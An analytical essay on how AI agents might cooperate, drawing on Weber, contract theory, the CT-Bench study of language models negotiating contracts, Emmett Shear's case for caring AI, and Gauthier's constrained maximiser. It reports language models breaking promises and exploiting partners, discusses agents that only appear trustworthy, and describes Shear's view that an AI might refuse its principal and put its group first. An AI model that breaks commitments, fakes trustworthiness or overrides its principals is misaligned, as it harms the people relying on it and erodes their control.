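Weber judged an order least stable when people follow it from expediency, more stable when they follow it from habit, and most stable when they believe it is binding, which he called belief in its legitimacy. For example, furniture removers advertise when many leases run out because it suits them, and they may stop when they please. A civil servant who arrives at the same hour every day would be penalized for staying away, but usually his sense of duty would trouble him as well. In his chapter on authority, Weber applied the same idea to rulers and their officials. A ruler's hold on his staff is relatively unstable if it rests only on material advantage. Custom, affection and ideals help, but even together they are not reliable enough, and every system of authority also tries to make people believe in its legitimacy.

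Weber gave little argument for the ranking, and it seems to contradict his remark that dealers in a free market, who each follow their own interests, often behave with far more stable regularity than if they felt bound by norms. The two claims are compatible if they concern different kinds of conduct. A dealer needs no rule to keep him selling at the market price, because selling for less would lose him money every day. But someone who signs a contract promises to do something that may soon stop being in his interest, so expediency is a poor guarantee that one side will do a night's work it no longer benefits from.

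In the part of *Economy and Society* on law, Weber wrote that many older contracts made a person another's brother, child, wife, vassal or comrade in arms. He called these status contracts. People who became brothers, often by a ritual such as sharing blood, changed their whole standing towards each other rather than agreeing to exchange particular services. The modern "purposive contract", whose model is the exchange of money, aims at one definite result and otherwise leaves the parties as they were. According to Krippner and Flores, Weber argued that purposive contracts would progressively displace status contracts.

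A tie like brotherhood covers more than a purposive contract but is harder to enforce. Nobody could write down everything that one brother owes another, so no court could enforce it all, but for the same reason the tie extends to events that neither of them foresaw. A purposive contract is easy to check but covers only what it specifies. Suppose that at two in the morning the publisher's agent finds that a third of the museum's inventory exists only as photographs of handwritten cards, and that reading them would take three times the computing its principal agreed to pay for. A brother would at least call to ask what to do, but the catalogue contract does not mention handwriting.

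### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Economists call a contract incomplete when it fails to settle what each party owes in every case. Some gaps exist because the parties did not foresee a case, or thought it too unlikely to be worth drafting for. Others exist because both parties know a fact that neither can prove to a judge. For example, both agents may know that the picture search was half-hearted, but the only evidence is a list of forty pictures that a careful search might also have produced. If AI agents make drafting cheap, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, they can close many of the gaps left by unforeseen or unlikely cases, but a longer contract does not help when a judge cannot establish what happened.

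Gaps do the most damage when one side has to spend money before the other side does its part. Suppose the publisher's agent can spend 4 units to build an index that is useful only for the museum's archive. The index will bring the publisher 6 units if the museum helps interpret the old records, and the publisher agrees to pay the museum 1 of them. Each side expects to gain 1 unit.

Once the index exists, the museum's agent asks for 3 units instead of 1. A court could punish an outright refusal to help, but the agent can answer questions slowly and vaguely until the publisher gives in. The publisher pays, because paying leaves it 1 unit worse off than if it had never started, while refusing would lose it all 4 units that it spent on the index. An agent that foresees this never builds the index, and both principals miss a gain they could have had. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

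Purely self-interested parties have some remedies. The museum could pay 2 of the 4 units beforehand, so that an even split of the 6 units afterwards leaves each side 1 unit ahead, but it would then have to worry about whether the publisher's agent will build a decent index with the money. Alternatively, one party could buy the other. A sense of obligation is another remedy. The museum's agent could gain 2 units by reopening the bargain, but if it would rather give up that gain than go back on an agreed price, the publisher can safely build the index.

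For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the American legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Buyers and sellers often exchanged printed forms whose terms contradicted each other, and nobody minded. One manufacturer, whose packaging was printed with customers' designs and could not be resold to anyone else, checked samples of its orders from four years. In each year, roughly 60% to 75% of the orders had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract. When something went wrong, people usually telephoned and sorted it out without mentioning legal rights. They widely accepted that a firm should honour its commitments and stand behind its product. Some also thought that insisting on a detailed contract showed distrust and turned cooperation into haggling.

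Macaulay's findings support this view only in part. The businessmen he interviewed also had self-interested reasons to keep their agreements, since they wanted to deal with each other again and worried about their reputations. Interviews cannot easily show whether someone kept his word because he felt obliged to or because he wanted next year's order. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that his sample might be misleading.

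Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, brought these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compared the reward that a designer gives a machine to a contract between the two, and argued that the reward will be incomplete for much the same reasons. One of their examples is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its designer never thought to account for vases. A human worker would walk round the vase, although her contract does not mention it either, because she knows what her employer, her workmates and if necessary a court would take the job to include. These unwritten terms come from her community, and the robot's reward lacks them.

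Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested building machines that can learn these terms by predicting which actions a community would condemn. This would help the publisher's agent with its handwritten cards, because it could work out what people in the trade would expect. But an agent can predict disapproval without accepting a duty. A robot that spares the vase only because it expects a penalty has no reason to spare it when the building is empty.

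### The inner cost of a broken promise

Suppose both agents in the catalogue deal have promised to do honest work, and the publisher's agent has a sense of duty, so it treats breaking a promise as a loss of *c* units, on top of whatever its principal gains or loses. The table gives the value that the publisher's agent places on each outcome.

| | Museum's agent cooperates | Museum's agent defects |
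|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Publisher's agent defects | 3 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Working is better in both columns once *c* exceeds 1, the same threshold as for the enforced payment in the earlier contract. With an inner cost of 1.5, working yields 2 and shirking 1.5 if the museum's agent works. If the museum's agent shirks, working yields 0 and shirking −0.5. The agent knows whether it did the job, so the inner cost applies without an inspector, even to a half-hearted picture search that no one could prove to a judge.

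Unlike the enforced payment, a sense of duty does not compensate an honest agent that meets a cheat, so it can replace the payment only when both sides have it.

Many people would say that a promise to work in return for work lapses if the other side shirks. On that understanding, the agent loses *c* only if it cheats a partner that kept faith. Suppose the publisher's agent thinks the museum's agent will work with probability *q*. It can expect 2*q* from working. From shirking it can expect *q*(3 − *c*) + (1 − *q*), which comes to 1 + 2*q* − *cq*. Working is at least as good when *cq* ≥ 1, or

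*c* ≥ 1/*q*.

The enforced payment had to exceed 1/*p*, where *p* was the chance that an inspection would catch the cheat. Here, the agent's confidence in its partner takes the place of *p*. An agent with an inner cost of 1.5 has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will keep its word, while one with an inner cost of 4 needs to be only a quarter sure. Two honest agents with modest inner costs can therefore both shirk because they suspect each other, without either doing wrong by its own standards.

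Writing duty as a number simplifies Weber's idea. An agent with an inner penalty of 1.5 units for breaking its word will keep it when the temptation is 1 unit and break it when the temptation is 2, whereas someone who acts on an absolute value does not weigh duty against temptation at all. But with a number, a designer can ask more precisely how large a temptation an agent's sense of duty has to withstand. A later section covers whether present models hold such obligations stably.

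### Contracts that language models negotiated

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested language models with both promises and contracts. Their game, CT-Bench, adapts an older research game called Colored Trails. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of sixteen squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Those two corners are green, and of the other fourteen squares, seven are red and seven are blue. Entering a square costs one chip of its colour. Red has fourteen red chips, Blue has fourteen blue ones, and each has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who does not gets nothing. The shortest route uses six of a player's sixteen chips, so the best possible score is 70 each.

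On 20 of the 80 boards, both players could finish alone. On another 20, neither could finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help.

In the main version of the game, players could only promise to pay for a number of each other's later moves, rather than swap chips directly, and the player who had promised decided whether to pay when the time came. One player usually had to pay first without knowing whether the other would. Six models each played against a copy of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, all older or smaller than today's best. GPT-4.1 played every board five times under each arrangement, and the others played once. As in *CoopEval*, where contracts secured most of the cooperative gain, the prompt told the models to be selfish. When they had only promises to rely on, the models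 failed to keep 32% of them on average, by choice or because they had run out of chips. Haiku failed to keep about 1% of its promises, and the smaller Qwen model failed to keep 94%.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract, in up to eight turns of conversation. Wyse and colleagues tried three kinds:

- In the code contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for. Another model, acting as judge, turned the agreement into a structured list, and both players had to accept it. A program then moved the chips automatically, and a player who could not supply a promised chip scored zero.
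- The plain-language contract began with the same negotiation, but nobody drew up a list. The judge reread the whole conversation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered it. If it did, the chip moved automatically.
- In the points contract, each player agreed to hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal, which gave the other a reason to help.

The plain-language contract was thus as enforceable as the code contract. The experiment compared two ways of recording what the players had agreed, not enforcement with trust. The table gives averages over all six models and all 80 boards.

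| Arrangement | Both players finished | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 77% |
| Code contract | 79% | 89% |
| Plain-language contract | 57% | 75% |
| Points contract | 62% | 78% |

On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games with promises only and in 79% with a code contract. Surprisingly, both finished in only 46% with a plain-language contract, even though it was enforceable.

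Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares a game, or 1.3 for each player, when each needed 2. The players had to make up the difference with ordinary promises, but under the plain-language contract they proposed only 1.4 such deals a game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under the code contract. When an agent declined to trade, it gave the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases under plain language and 74% under code. The agents behaved as if the contract covered their whole route. Wyse and colleagues found the same pattern in a version where chips changed hands at once. In that version, the joint score on these boards was 93% of the maximum without a contract and 64% with one in plain language.

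These agents did not notice the gaps in their contracts, or did not think them worth filling, whereas economists usually worry that the parties to an incomplete contract will exploit its gaps. The agents' failure to fill the gaps is clearer in the results for single models. This table gives the average score per player, out of 70, on the boards where each player needed the other.

| Model, playing a copy of itself | Promises only | Code contract | Plain-language contract |
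|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

Haiku, which hardly ever broke a promise, achieved the highest possible score without any contract and did worse with either of these two. The small Qwen model, which broke nearly all its promises, gained greatly from both. GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises and gained a little from code. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit this view, which suggests that contracts help most when agents cannot rely on each other's word.

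When different models were paired, one kept a larger share of its promises than the other. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 81 of its own 109. When the small Qwen model moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen let GPT-4.1 help it reach the goal and then stopped helping in return, and it averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. Both models did better with a code contract, under which Qwen scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5.

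These results don't show why Haiku kept its promises. Even a selfish player has good reason to hand over promised chips while it still needs its partner's. An agent deciding to honour a promise gives this reason in one sample of reasoning that Wyse and colleagues print. A better test is what players do once they no longer need help. On some boards, one player held chips of the colour needed for both squares next to the goal, so it could secure its own route and then leave the other player stranded. Players in that position broke about 30% of their promises at the last step. A points contract, which gave them a stake in the other player's success, reduced this to 21%.

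The effects of contracts also depended on which agent needed help. On the boards where only Blue needed help, the code contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Points contracts were harsher on Blue. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for all 20 of the points Blue would earn by finishing, in return for a single red chip, and settled for 18. This is the kind of unequal bargaining power the Legal Realists described.

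### When a fine takes the place of a duty

A contract might weaken the sense of duty it relies on to fill its gaps. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known evidence for this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections gradually rose to about twice their earlier number. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents went on arriving late. There was no similar rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

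One explanation is that the parents had felt they ought not to keep a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. The same can happen in the catalogue deal. An agent works honestly if its sense of duty lowers its payoff from shirking by 1.2. If a fine of 0.5 replaces that sense of duty, shirking against an honest partner yields 2.5 and working yields 2, so the agent shirks. On these numbers, the small fine is worse than none. A fine of 1.5 would make the agent work again even without the sense of duty, at least where somebody can collect the fine.

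Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve duty. The agreement between the parents and the centre was incomplete, since it did not specify what would happen to a parent who was always late. A cautious parent might have feared that the centre would turn the child away. Parents learned from the fine that the centre would charge only 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

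In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008), the economist Samuel Bowles reviewed the wider evidence and argued that an incentive can give people the impression that selfishness is appropriate, or that whoever set it distrusts them. Four years later, in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences: Substitutes or Complements?*, he and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often displaced people's moral motives but sometimes, though apparently less often, strengthened them. Ireland's small tax on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002 with a public campaign about litter, cut their use by around 90%. Shoppers seem to have understood the tax as a reminder of what they owed their neighbours rather than as the price of a bag.

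The size of the incentive matters too. In another study by Gneezy and Rustichini, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), pairs of students collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs who received 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs who received 10% collected 219, still less than the unpaid pairs.

The plain-language contracts in CT-Bench had an effect that looks similar, since agents with one did less for each other outside it, but the cause may well be different. The models had instructions to be selfish, so there was probably little sense of duty to displace. If enforcement had discouraged the agents from helping, the code contract should have had the same effect, and it did not. Players under a code contract had also seen a short list of the covered squares before they accepted it, while those under a plain-language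 contract had only a long conversation to consult. An agent that loses track of what it agreed might easily conclude that the contract covers its whole route. Mistaken transfers by the judge are an unlikely cause, because Wyse and colleagues found only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since GPT-4.1's rate of joint finishes under the plain-language contract shifted by ten percentage points between its first run and the full set of five.

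The researchers could help separate the explanations by giving the plain-language players a list of the squares that their contract leaves uncovered. If the players started trading again, they had only misread their agreement, and a better summary would fix the problem. If they still refused, the researchers would have to ask whether having a contract had changed what the players thought they owed each other.

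## The view that agents must care about one another

Suppose the museum's agent, while searching the archive, notices that the publisher's draft names the wrong person under a portrait. A warning would take almost no effort. But the deal covers only the picture search, nobody would ever learn that the agent had noticed, and the two sides may never deal again. An agent that keeps agreements out of self-interest or duty has no reason to speak up, but one that gives weight to how the publisher fares does.

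The case for care rests on situations that other supports for cooperation don't cover. A contract covers only what the parties agreed, reputation covers only what others can observe, and repeated dealings encourage cooperation only between partners that expect to meet again. Agents that care about one another can cooperate without these conditions, and nobody has to pay for an inspector, a deposit or a judge.

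### "The real system is care"

Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, makes this case for AI. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast recorded in July 2025, he argued that most people don't want to be criminals, because they care about the people around them and about what kind of person crime would make them. In his view, "the real system is care", and police forces and immune systems exist only for the cases that care misses.

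Shear runs Softmax, a research lab that studies what it calls organic alignment. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes this as a process in which individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, "the healthy development and flourishing of the group as a whole". For example, liver cells and muscle cells do different work, but both serve the organism. Softmax contrasts this with control, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Control fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which will happen more often as the system becomes more capable.

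Shear wants AI systems that understand which groups they are part of and try to remain in them. A cell plays its part in a group without knowing it. A dog, he thinks, experiences being part of its pack, but only people ask whether this is the right pack and choose to stay or leave. Such AI systems would have to keep learning from the people and agents around them, whereas developers now train a model and then freeze it. He says current models can't do this. He sets aside whether such a system would feel anything, since for his purposes it only has to act as if it cares.

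Much of the argument relies on a comparison with cells, which fits agents with different principals badly. The cells of a body descend from a single cell and mostly live or die together, while the museum and the publisher can stop working together at any time. The appeal to mutual dependence is also doubtful, because an agent that wants its group to flourish because it needs the group may lose interest once it can manage alone. Its loyalty would then be a form of expediency. Shear answers that anyone who depends on a group and wants to stay in it cannot help wanting it to do well. Researchers could test this claim on learning agents. Softmax now runs leagues of multiplayer games in which people's coding agents compete and cooperate, but so far its case rests more on analogy than on results.

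### A weight on the other side's payoff

Economists often represent care by adding a fraction, *α*, of the other party's payoff to the agent's own. When *α* is 0, the agent is selfish, and when *α* is 1, it counts the other principal's gains as much as its own principal's. The table shows how the publisher's agent, if it cares, values each outcome of the catalogue deal.

| | Museum's agent cooperates | Museum's agent defects |
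|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent cooperates | 2 + 2*α* | 3*α* |
| Publisher's agent defects | 3 | 1 + *α* |

If the museum's agent works, working is better for the publisher's agent when 2 + 2*α* > 3. If the museum's agent shirks, working is better when 3*α* > 1 + *α*. Both conditions simplify to *α* > 1/2. With an *α* of 0.6, for example, working is worth 3.2 and shirking 3 in the first column, and working is worth 1.8 and shirking 1.6 in the second.

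An agent that cares this much, with an *α* above one half, works honestly whatever it expects of its partner. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium between two such agents. It can be one between agents whose sense of duty lapses when the other side cheats, because each may shirk if it suspects the other will.

The threshold is one half because a night's work costs 1 unit and brings the other side 2. More generally, *α* must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. A job that costs 1 and brings 10 needs an *α* just above 0.1, while one that brings only 1.2 needs more than 0.83. A caring agent therefore helps only when the benefit is large enough relative to the cost, and it can use this rule to fill gaps in a contract. For example, reading the museum's handwritten cards would cost the publisher's agent 2 units more than planned. With an *α* of 0.6, it reads them if they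 are worth more than about 3.3 units to the museum. Otherwise it leaves them out and tells the museum, since sending a message takes little effort.

### Where care fails

If only the publisher's agent cares, it works while the museum's agent shirks, leaving the publisher with 0 and the museum with 3. The caring agent still prefers this outcome, which it values at 1.8, to mutual shirking, which it values at 1.6. After ten such deals, the publisher has spent 10 units and received nothing, the museum is 20 units ahead, and the caring agent's preferences still give it no reason to stop. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but may also have made them easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Competition may then remove the caring agents, as it removed GPT-4o when Tewolde and colleagues let better-scoring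 models spread without a mechanism.

Care is also a weak defence against hold-up, where one side reopens a bargain after the other has invested. A hold-up only transfers value. When the museum's agent demands 3 units instead of the agreed 1, the museum gains 2 and the publisher loses 2. A caring agent values the change at 2 − 2*α*, which is positive for any *α* below 1. So an agent with an *α* of 0.6 would work all night for a stranger, because honest work creates value, but would still demand more from a partner that had already built its index. A sense of duty to keep the agreed price would stop it. Fidelity to agreements is therefore useful even in agents that have been successfully designed to care.

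Some problems remain even when everyone cares a great deal. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay published by Softmax, discusses an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If most people press blue, everybody lives. If most press red, only those who pressed red live. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should press blue if a blue majority is likely, but if most people will press red, pressing blue only adds another death. Agarwal concludes that the right choice is to vote with the majority, so a caring person still has to predict what others will do.

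Agarwal also warns that learned habits of kindness can be exploited, and proposes training agents among other agents, in settings where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have real consequences. The norms that emerge should not "require everyone to be a saint". Even at Softmax, then, the approach relies on incentives as well as care.

### Caring for whom

The *α* in the table applies to a single counterpart, but an agent might care about several parties. Suppose the museum's agent finishes early and its principal lets it use the leftover computing as it likes. It could tidy captions for the publisher, who would gain 2 units. It could correct the colours in files for the printer, who is working on the same book and would gain 2.5. Or it could clean up scans for a school that has nothing to do with the book and would gain 3.

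An agent that cares only about its counterpart tidies the captions, while one that cares equally about everyone it could affect helps the school. If the museum, publisher and printer have come to see themselves as a team, an agent moved by that feeling corrects the colours, because that does the most for the team.

Only the last agent stands in a communal relationship in Weber's sense. An agent that cares for everyone has no special tie to anybody, and one that cares for its counterpart may not be cared for in return. Belonging must be mutual. Shear judges whether he is part of a group by whether its members treat him as part of it, and he expects AI systems to do the same. On his account, people who treat capable AI systems purely as tools would teach those systems that they are outsiders.

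Shear thinks that wider care has to grow out of such local ties, from family to neighbourhood to city, and that nobody can skip the steps. He rejects the idea that an AI system can be aligned in the abstract, without being aligned to anyone in particular. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government programme on mathematically verified AI safety, has turned instead to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) describes this turn as a path to coalitions of aligned AI systems. If such truths exist and capable agents can find them, agents that have never met could share values without first sharing a history. Shear considers it an illusion that anyone reaches settled knowledge of what is right.

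The choice also matters to a principal. Suppose the museum's agent discovers that a retired photographer is about to license a picture to the publisher for a tenth of the usual fee. An agent that cares about everyone affected tells the photographer, while one that cares only about the publisher keeps quiet. An agent moved by group feeling would tend to keep quiet too, unless it counts the photographer as part of the team.

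### Building care into learning agents

Reinforcement learning offers a direct way to make a program care, because the program learns to pursue whatever its designer rewards. The simplest prosocial reward adds part of the other agents' reward to the learner's own, as *α* does. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues tried inequity aversion instead, a preference that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain how people behave in experiments. An inequity-averse agent loses some reward when it has less than others, as if from envy, and some when it has more, as if from guilt. The researchers tested these agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the simulated worlds in which others later tested contracts. Guilt helped agents learn to clean the river in Cleanup, and envy helped protect the apples in Harvest because envious agents punished greedy pickers.

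Inequity aversion affects the catalogue deal differently from *α*. The agent loses *g* for each unit it is ahead and *e* for each unit it is behind. Against an honest partner, shirking yields 3 − 3*g* and working yields 2, so the agent works if *g* exceeds one third. Against a shirker, working yields −3*e* and shirking yields 1, so the agent always shirks. A cheat cannot exploit the agent for long if the agent learns from experience, but mutual defection is an equilibrium again. With *g* and *e* both at 0.5, the agent works only if it is at least five-sixths sure that its partner will work.

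Language models already have habits from earlier training, so researchers change their preferences by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 4 and its partner got 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2", never used the words "cooperate" or "defect", and listed both players' moves from the previous round. The opponent was either another learning model or a program playing tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move. The researchers compared four rewards.

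| Reward | What the model earned for each move | Nearest basis of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | Self-interest |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated, otherwise nothing | Felt obligation |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus its partner's | Care, with *α* = 1 |
| Game plus deontological | Its own points, less the same penalty | Self-interest and obligation |

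With these payoffs, an *α* above one third is enough for cooperation, so the utilitarian reward strongly encouraged it. Each act of cooperation raised the two players' total by 2 points, whatever the partner did.

After fine-tuning with the deontological reward, the model followed that reward's norm nearly 100% of the time. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could also unlearn that strategy when the researchers switched to a moral reward halfway through training. The first result is evidence for trained obligation rather than care, however, because the deontological reward took no account of the partner's points.

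Tennant and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but always cooperating did harm in some cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values the players' combined payoff makes the same moves as one that has merely learned a habit of cooperating. In a game where the move that looks cooperative lowers the combined payoff, only the agent with the habit keeps choosing that move.

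*MoralReason* (2025) raises a broader doubt about what the model had learned. The test games closely resembled the training game and the training was long, so good results on them are weak evidence that the model had learned a general moral principle. The training also scored only the model's moves, not the reasoning behind them. Because each game had just two players, the other player was the model's counterpart, its group and everyone affected, so the experiment could not show which of these the model had learned to care about, if any.

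Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a simpler method. They used economists' formulas to calculate how a self-interested player and a moral one would act in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples of those choices. Their moral player is based on *homo moralis*, a type of agent from behavioural economics that gives some weight to how it would fare if the other party acted the same way. In the catalogue deal, an agent that gives this consideration a weight above one half works honestly whatever its partner does, just like an agent with an *α* above one half. But it places no value on the partner's gain. If the publisher no longer needed the pictures, only the agent that cared about the publisher would look for something else that might help.

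### Generosity with someone else's money

In training, Tennant and colleagues asked the model which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points". Under the utilitarian reward, it learned to give answers that could lower its score. A principal who asked the same question and meant it would have good reason to feel cheated. Although people may give up their own evenings to help others, an agent that does a free night's work for the publisher is giving away the museum's money.

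One reply is that duty to the principal can set limits within which an agent is free to care. Much of what a caring agent would do takes almost nothing from the principal, such as warning the other side about a caption, or choosing the delivery time that suits it when the museum has no preference. For help that takes more, the museum could tell its agent never to accept a worse result, on average, than the 1 unit the museum keeps without a deal. If the publisher's agent will work with probability *q*, honest work brings the museum 2*q* on average, so the rule allows honest work when *q* is at least one half. An agent with an *α* of 0.6 would then cooperate at even odds, while the dutiful agent with an inner cost of 1.5 had to be two-thirds sure.

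The limit protects the museum but makes care less attractive, because the agent again has to judge its partner before it works. It also won't satisfy a principal who wants the most it can get, since shirking would bring the museum 1 + 2*q* on average, one unit more than honest work at any *q*. Each principal does best with a selfish agent, whatever kind the other side has, yet both do better if both send caring agents than if both send selfish ones. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing agents, as the agents did in choosing actions. Some principals will see the choice differently because they care about the other side. Someone haggling with a colleague over a second-hand book may not want an agent that gets the best possible price.

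Shear would not accept the limit as stated. He regards an AI system that simply does what its user wants as a tool, and thinks very powerful tools of this kind are dangerous. He prefers an agent more like a good soldier, who follows orders because that serves the country and would put the country first if the two conflicted. Such an agent might refuse if the museum told it to shirk. The publisher would welcome such an agent on the other side, but the museum might hesitate to hire it unless its good character brought better deals. The publisher's agent would have to recognise a caring agent before the night's work began for that to happen.

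## The view that a readable disposition can serve as a contract

A selfish agent serves its principal best only while the other side cannot tell what kind of agent it is. If the publisher's agent could tell, it would work honestly for a museum agent that keeps its agreements and shirk with one that does not, so the museum would lose money by sending a selfish agent. A disposition that others can read would then serve as a contract. People who hold this view want both good rules and good agents, so they ask designers to build agents that keep their agreements and to let others check that they do.

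### Church membership as a credit reference

Weber came across a human version of this arrangement when he toured the United States in 1904. In *The Protestant Sects and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1906, he reported that Americans about to do business with a stranger often wanted to know which church he belonged to. In North Carolina he watched a Baptist congregation baptise a man in a cold pond, and heard that the man planned to open a bank. The congregation admitted people only after looking into how they lived, so anyone in the district, Baptist or not, could take the man's membership as evidence that he would handle their money honestly.

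The Baptist sects, which Weber placed among the main forms of ascetic Protestantism in *The Religious Foundations of Worldly Asceticism*, admitted only adults who had shown that they lived by strict rules, and could expel them if they stopped. Membership was therefore evidence of character, unlike membership of a church that people are born into. A lender could rely on it without sharing the borrower's faith or liking him. But a man who only wanted customers had as much reason to be baptized as an honest man, and the arrangement worked only as long as the congregation could tell them apart.

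### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier turned the idea into an argument about rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most in each situation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners she expects to cooperate, even when she would gain by cheating them, and defects on everyone else. Gauthier argued that it is in a person's interest to have the second disposition, because others will make deals with her that they would refuse to make with a known cheat. In Weber's terms, expediency is the reason to acquire the disposition, but someone who has acquired it keeps her agreements without considering again whether doing so is expedient.

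A disposition can serve as a contract only if others have some idea of what it is. Gauthier called a person transparent if others can see her intentions completely. Nobody thinks that people are transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that they predict one another well enough to count as "translucent". It adds that firms and countries may be easier to read because they often have to deliberate in public.

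We can use the payoffs of the catalogue deal (2 each if both work, 1 each if both shirk, 3 for a lone shirker and 0 for its partner) to work out how much translucency is enough. Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population. When two constrained agents meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and both work; otherwise both shirk. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for a constrained agent with probability *q* and works while the other shirks; otherwise both shirk.

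A constrained agent meets another with probability *r* and then expects 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With probability 1 − *r* it meets a straightforward agent and expects 1 − *q*. Its average is

*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward agent expects 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from a constrained partner and 1 from any other. Its average is

*r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*rq*.

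The constrained disposition pays better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained agents, *r* | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

When half the population is constrained, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained agent averages 1.3 and a straightforward one 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the averages are 1.25 and 1.3, so the straightforward agent does better. The disposition is hardest to establish where it is rare, because the few agents that have it seldom meet each other and mostly meet cheats.

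The main objection is that an agent would do better still by only appearing to be constrained. An agent that always shirks, but that constrained agents mistake for one of their own 80% of the time, averages 1.8 in the same population, well above the honest agent's 1.3. As such impostors replace clumsier cheats, *q* rises towards *p* and the ratio falls towards 1, while the condition requires a ratio above 2 even when nearly everyone is constrained. Gauthier expected constrained maximisers to get better at recognising one another, since their gains depend on it. But cheats have just as good a reason to improve their disguise, and the argument doesn't show which side will win.

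Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's reasoning may hold only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, nobody can treat *r* as given. For AI agents, this objection applies to the designers. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a designer does better to build a constrained agent if more than a third of the others do, and a selfish one if fewer do. A market that starts with selfish agents could therefore stay selfish, although every principal would gain if the designers switched together.

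An agent may also abandon an intention that others can see. Even if the museum's agent sincerely intends to work tonight, the publisher's agent has to ask why it would carry on once shirking becomes more advantageous. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this question by treating a disposition as a fixed program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his approach, a conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and transparent agents may do better if they can bind themselves to such an algorithm than if they decide anew each time. Software can bind itself in this way, though people seldom can.

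### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

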